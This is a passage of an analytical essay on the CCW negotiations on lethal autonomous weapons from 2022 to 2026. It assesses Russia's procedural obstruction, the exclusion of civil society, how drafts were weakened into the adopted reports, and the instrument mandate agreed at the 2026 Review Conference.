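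Russia explained its view of observers more fully at later CCW meetings. In November 2023 it argued that they should speak only in informal mode. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that a year later Russia called the chapter of the rules on observers vague and complained that observers' statements had become politicised. Russia proposed that non-governmental bodies attend only official plenary meetings and each make one "nonpoliticized" statement after states had finished their discussion. Austria replied that a state could already raise a point of order against an inappropriate statement. Germany doubted that an annual meeting had the power to reinterpret the rules so drastically.

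Concern about politicised statements might justify limits on speaking, but it does not explain why people who were only listening had to leave in May 2023. Confidentiality would be a better reason, since negotiators often compromise more easily in private, but Russia's stated complaints were about the rules and the statements.

Acheson's editorial of 20 May 2023 notes that delegations were still negotiating late on Friday night but does not mention the exclusion. Reaching Critical Will had already criticised the practice in the bulletin's edition on the November 2022 annual meeting, describing the CCW as increasingly hostile to civil society "because of one delegation", Russia, which kept campaigners out of informal meetings that used to be open. Russia also objected when other states said it was "blocking" things, because the word does not appear in the rules of procedure.

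### The charge of complicity

Noor wrote in July 2022 that states which insisted on keeping the talks in the CCW were "now complicit in the deadlock". Acheson repeated the charge the same week, attributing it to Stop Killer Robots. A year later Moyes criticised Britain, France and Germany for claiming that the CCW was the right place for the issue, then accused states that profess a commitment to international rules of using CCW procedure to justify their inaction.

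The charge is about the choice of forum, and it doesn't fit the procedural disputes well. "A handful of heavily militarised states" reasonably describes the opposition to a treaty, but most of the procedural obstruction came from Russia. India joined Russia against civil society, and three other states shared Russia's doubts about remote meetings. However, the United Kingdom and the United States, which opposed a treaty, defended the campaigners' right to stay in 2022, and France and the United States had wanted to continue meeting during the pandemic.

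A weaker version of the charge is easier to defend. The other states kept adapting to Russia's demands. They accepted informal talks in March 2022 and went on negotiating after the observers had left in May 2023. Each concession preserved some of the work but also showed Russia that its tactic had few consequences for it. Refusing would have had drawbacks too, since in March it would probably have meant losing all five days. Noor and Moyes would answer that this is why states should negotiate elsewhere, but a government can reject that advice without approving of what Russia did.

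### Reporting on meetings behind closed doors

Reaching Critical Will followed the March 2022 session by webcast, so when the webcast stopped it had to rely on people in the room. Acheson states that the reporting for those three days is second-hand, and the text uses "reportedly" and "apparently" throughout. The reporting is good evidence of which proposals delegations discussed, because the papers survive, but weaker evidence of how many delegations supported those proposals.

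Civil society was excluded from the talks on the last night of the May 2023 session in Geneva. This included Moyes, who had attended the session, according to Moyes and Sohrabi (2023) in *Article 36 Podcast episode 15*. Stop Killer Robots writes that militarised states used the private talks to strip the draft of useful content, but it cites no delegate who was there. Readers can compare the draft with the adopted report to see what was deleted, though not who asked for each deletion.

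The bulletin's coverage was more careful that November, when a dispute over observers forced the whole annual meeting to be held informally. In *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes*, Varella and Acheson (2023) say that they could not cover the talks on the draft report, and that delegations discussed the GGE's new mandate only behind closed doors. They still conclude, based on public positions and the final text, that governments intent on these weapons can manipulate the CCW.

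Acheson argued in July 2022 that shutting out civil society would hide nothing, because every statement and paper already showed who was blocking progress and why. This is true of Russia's general position, which Russia often stated publicly. The argument is less reliable for a state such as Cuba, which supports a treaty but which SIPRI lists among the main opponents of the 2021 draft.

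## What counted as success in 2022 and 2023

The GGE ended both 2022 and 2023 by adopting a report that no state blocked, but Acheson judged both years failures. In *Road to nowhere*, Acheson objected that delegations had deleted every conclusion about what kinds of control over these weapons are necessary, and asked which states were ready for a legally binding instrument. Between the two sessions of 2023, Acheson (2023) called in *Taking on the War-Builders* for treaty negotiations to begin at once and treated voluntary guidelines as a half-measure. By this standard, a session succeeds if it moves states towards a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and requires meaningful human control over the rest. The campaign seeks such a treaty, though Acheson would prefer a total ban. No known verdict on either year is signed by Geyer.

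Two easier standards are whether the group agreed on a report at all, and whether governments' positions moved closer together, even if the report doesn't show it. The first is a poor test, because a chair can nearly always get agreement by cutting whatever any delegation dislikes. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, reports that Belgium called this habit a "consensus spree".

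### July 2022: the report loses its conclusions

Damico's opening draft for July 2022 was short. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2022), it made three main points: compliance with international humanitarian law depends on human judgement and control suited to the context, states must never use some types of autonomous weapon, and they must control and limit the use of the others. Boulanin adds that the draft covered states' responsibility for wrongful acts. In *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022), Moyes called Damico's points "succinct but valuable".

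The adopted report, which the United Nations issued in August, kept only the part about responsibility in recognisable form. It lists the kinds of proposal delegations had made, from a treaty to no further legal measures, without choosing between them. It confirms that a state is responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons, and that both states and the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law, all of which was already law. By naming people, the report places the duty on humans and not on machines, but it doesn't settle how much control a commander needs in order to comply, which was the point in dispute.

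The session fell short of its own mandate as well as the campaigners' standard. The group's mandate was to "elaborate" possible measures, but the report records only that it "discussed the elaboration" of them. For 2023 the group recommended the same task, except that it should "intensify" its consideration of proposals. Acheson wrote that states had simply rolled the mandate over, which is roughly accurate.

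Other observers also criticized the document. The ICRC complained that the conclusions did not acknowledge the specific challenges of autonomous weapons or offer direction on addressing them. Boulanin writes that the group gave up substantive conclusions to get its report. Moyes asked whether it was justified to spend more than $300,000 on meetings where participants could agree only that the meetings had taken place.

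Boulanin and Moyes were more positive about the state of the debate than about the report. Boulanin argued that positions had moved closer, since most states could now accept the two tiers of prohibition and regulation. Even the United States and its partners, who had proposed voluntary good practices, said their proposal was not necessarily incompatible with the two tiers. Moyes saw delegations consolidating around the view that human control in practice requires users to understand how a system functions and to restrict where and for how long it operates.

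Acheson did not dispute this. Boulanin cites an Acheson editorial for the claim that most states could accept two tiers, though the chapter also relies on states' working papers and UN recordings. Acheson and Boulanin differ over how much this convergence matters when a few states can keep it out of the report.

The convergence was also shallower than it looked, because delegations had agreed on two tiers but not on where to draw the line between them. *Mitigating risk means prohibiting autonomous weapon systems* (Acheson, 2022) describes a joint paper in which France, Germany and other European states drew the line roughly where France had in 2021, prohibiting only lethal systems that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Ireland warned the group that saying "weapons that are illegal are illegal" would satisfy neither the mandate nor the public.

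### May 2023: a prohibition that may prohibit nothing

Ten months later the group adopted a sentence very like the one Ireland had warned about. Damico, the chair, had again started from a stronger text. His draft of 6 May, GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023), was longer and more specific than the 2022 draft. Fifty-two states backed it in a joint statement and others called it a minimum, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023). The table compares the draft with the adopted conclusions as the ICRC, Acheson and Stop Killer Robots quote or describe them.

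| Subject | Damico's draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Systems that, once activated, can identify, select, track and apply force to targets without further human intervention | No agreed definition |
| Prohibition | No deployment or use if users cannot anticipate and control the effects of attacks, as the law requires in the circumstances | No use if the weapons are "incapable of being used in compliance with" humanitarian law |
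| Targets, duration, area and scale | Development and deployment "must include possible measures, where appropriate" to control or limit them | States should limit them "when necessary" |
| Predictability | Measures, where appropriate, to make systems sufficiently predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable | Deleted |
| Next mandate | To develop "a single set of measures" by consensus | Left to the CCW's annual meeting in November |

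The draft also had many escape clauses. It contained no ban on weapons that target people and did not recommend negotiating a treaty. If the group had adopted it unchanged, the campaign would still have been far from its goal, though it could have claimed some progress.

The most important change was to the prohibition. Suppose a weapon attacks anything with the shape and heat of a military truck. Its user may be able to foresee what it will hit in an empty desert, but not in a town full of delivery vans. Damico's wording would rule the weapon out in the town because it refers to the circumstances of use. The adopted wording would not, because it covers only weapons that are incapable of lawful use, and an army could use this one lawfully in the desert. Humanitarian law still forbids the attack in the town, but it already did before the GGE met.

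Circumstances matter this much because the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of a strike (ICRC, 2026). The user therefore has to judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, which is possible only under strict constraints.

ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) also objects that the prohibition covers the use of unlawful weapons but not their development, does not address the ethical case against targeting people, and gives no guidance on which types of weapon could never comply. The ICRC concluded that the prohibition "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks". Moyes called the formulation circular.

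Russia's argument in March helps explain why it could accept the sentence. According to *Taking on the War-Builders*, Russia held that states need to prohibit only weapons that clearly could never be used within the law. It added that armies already operate highly autonomous weapons, so all such weapons may be lawful in some circumstances. The adopted sentence sets nearly the same test, and on Russia's reading there may be no weapon that fails it.

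The report still had some value. The ICRC described it as a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations that could be the basis for new rules, and considered the limits on targets, duration, area and scale important. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) highlights the duty to comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. That duty covers design and development, which the prohibition omits. Stop Killer Robots, which called the prohibition "a meaningless tautology", acknowledged that the report now recognised the need for control.

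The campaign also said the paragraph on limits arguably weakens existing law, because "when necessary" lets each state decide whether to impose any limits. The ICRC's reading is more convincing. A non-binding report can't release a state from its treaty obligations, though a government might quote "when necessary" to defend a loose interpretation of them.

In *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, Acheson wrote that states were "no closer" to prohibiting or restricting autonomous weapons. The editorial is right that caveats had turned commitments into suggestions, but it is less accurate about national legal reviews. Acheson writes that a state need not refrain from developing or using a weapon even if it finds that international law would prohibit the weapon's deployment. That is a fair criticism about development, but the report does say that weapons incapable of lawful use must not be used.

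"No closer" is also slightly too harsh. In July 2022 the GGE had not agreed that any autonomous weapon was off limits. In May 2023 it adopted both tiers, at least in outline. The group of states around the United States had also moved, from offering "principles and good practices" in 2022 to tabling draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures" in 2023. Acheson still counted the American proposal as voluntary guidelines, and it did not commit its sponsors to a treaty. Despite these changes, 2023 was a failure by RCW's standard.

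Moyes explained that Russia, China, India and the United States accepted the extra substance as a tactic, because agreeing to nothing would have made a rival process more likely. Moyes has no direct evidence of their motives, and Russia had been content with a nearly empty report in 2022. If the explanation is right, though, the threat to leave the CCW was making the CCW more productive, which is a reason to keep the threat credible but not necessarily to carry it out.

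Governments that defended the talks tended to defend the forum more than its reports. According to Moyes, seven governments, including Norway, the Netherlands and Germany, asked Damico in July 2022 to include language promoting the CCW as the only place to discuss the subject. The United States did not support them, but it did defend the process in March 2023. The Palestinian delegate had asked the others to imagine that they did not know which country they represented, large or small, arms producer or importer, and had pointed out that existing law did not codify predictability, explainability and traceability, although nearly everyone accepted their importance. The United States replied that states should "trust the process", since delegations in multilateral talks will always have different perspectives.

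Two months later the GGE dropped predictability, explainability and traceability from its conclusions. This weakened the case for trust, but one session is not much evidence against an argument for patience.

### Was the CCW a dead end?

In November 2023, the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026 (*Final report*, 2023). It asked the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. Acheson had predicted in May that the new mandate would be exactly or more or less the same as the last, but it changed more than that.

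The United States had objected to the word "instrument" in December 2021 but accepted it at the November meeting, with a rider that left room for a political declaration. Damico's May draft had asked only for "measures", so on this point the meeting went further than the chair had proposed. The GCSP (2024), a security policy centre in Geneva, welcomed the mandate as "a concrete step". The headline of Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* called the meeting's outcomes lowest common denominator.

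A month later the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/241, its first on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Russia and India, either of which could have blocked it in the CCW, voted against it but could not stop it. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, but it did not open negotiations.

Under the new mandate the GGE worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised between sessions. Even Article 36 found "useful elements" in it in *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), though it urged states to start negotiating without delay. The GGE's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) restored some of what states had removed in 2022 and 2023, including human judgement and control and the phrase "in the circumstances of their use". It would also prohibit states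 from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which addressed the ICRC's complaint that the 2023 prohibition applied only to use. The text was still a draft, and no state had agreed to be bound by it.

In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Varella reports that the number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined, and called it essential that the Review Conference launch negotiations. RCW was again pressing governments to get a treaty mandate from the CCW, nearly three years after Acheson had said it was time to leave. At the March session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care".

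The GGE held its last session under the mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A UN transcript records that Peru called the provisions on responsibility and accountability "major achievements" and that Ireland thought the draft report very solid. Peru wanted some rules, having told the GGE in 2023 that it rejected weapons which "shoot on their own". But both delegations were talking about a draft, which Peru was also urging the others not to undo. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, agrees with Human Rights Watch that the group then adopted a watered-down version, and blames the United States and Russia for weakening the text.

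Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with another dispute over observers' rights. Løvold writes that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The 98 states counted in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* would be about three quarters of the CCW's parties if all of them have joined the convention.

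Over the last two days the majority gave up one term after another. The protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the parties had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they would settle later.

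Løvold supports a treaty outside the CCW and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, because the final talks were closed. The account of the last night is more specific about Russia's objections than about American ones. But the weakness of the final mandate is clear from its wording.

Acheson's judgement has held up for more than three years as a forecast that the CCW would not agree to negotiate a treaty. The majority for a treaty grew, but the consensus rule kept it from starting negotiations, much as the editorials had predicted. However, "nowhere" is wrong as a description of the work itself. In 2021 both "negotiate" and "instrument" had dropped out of the mandate. In 2026 the parties lost "negotiate" again but kept "instrument", after the GGE had agreed on elements for an instrument.

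The General Assembly had not produced a treaty either. The governments that wanted binding rules had not yet used their majorities there to start negotiating them.
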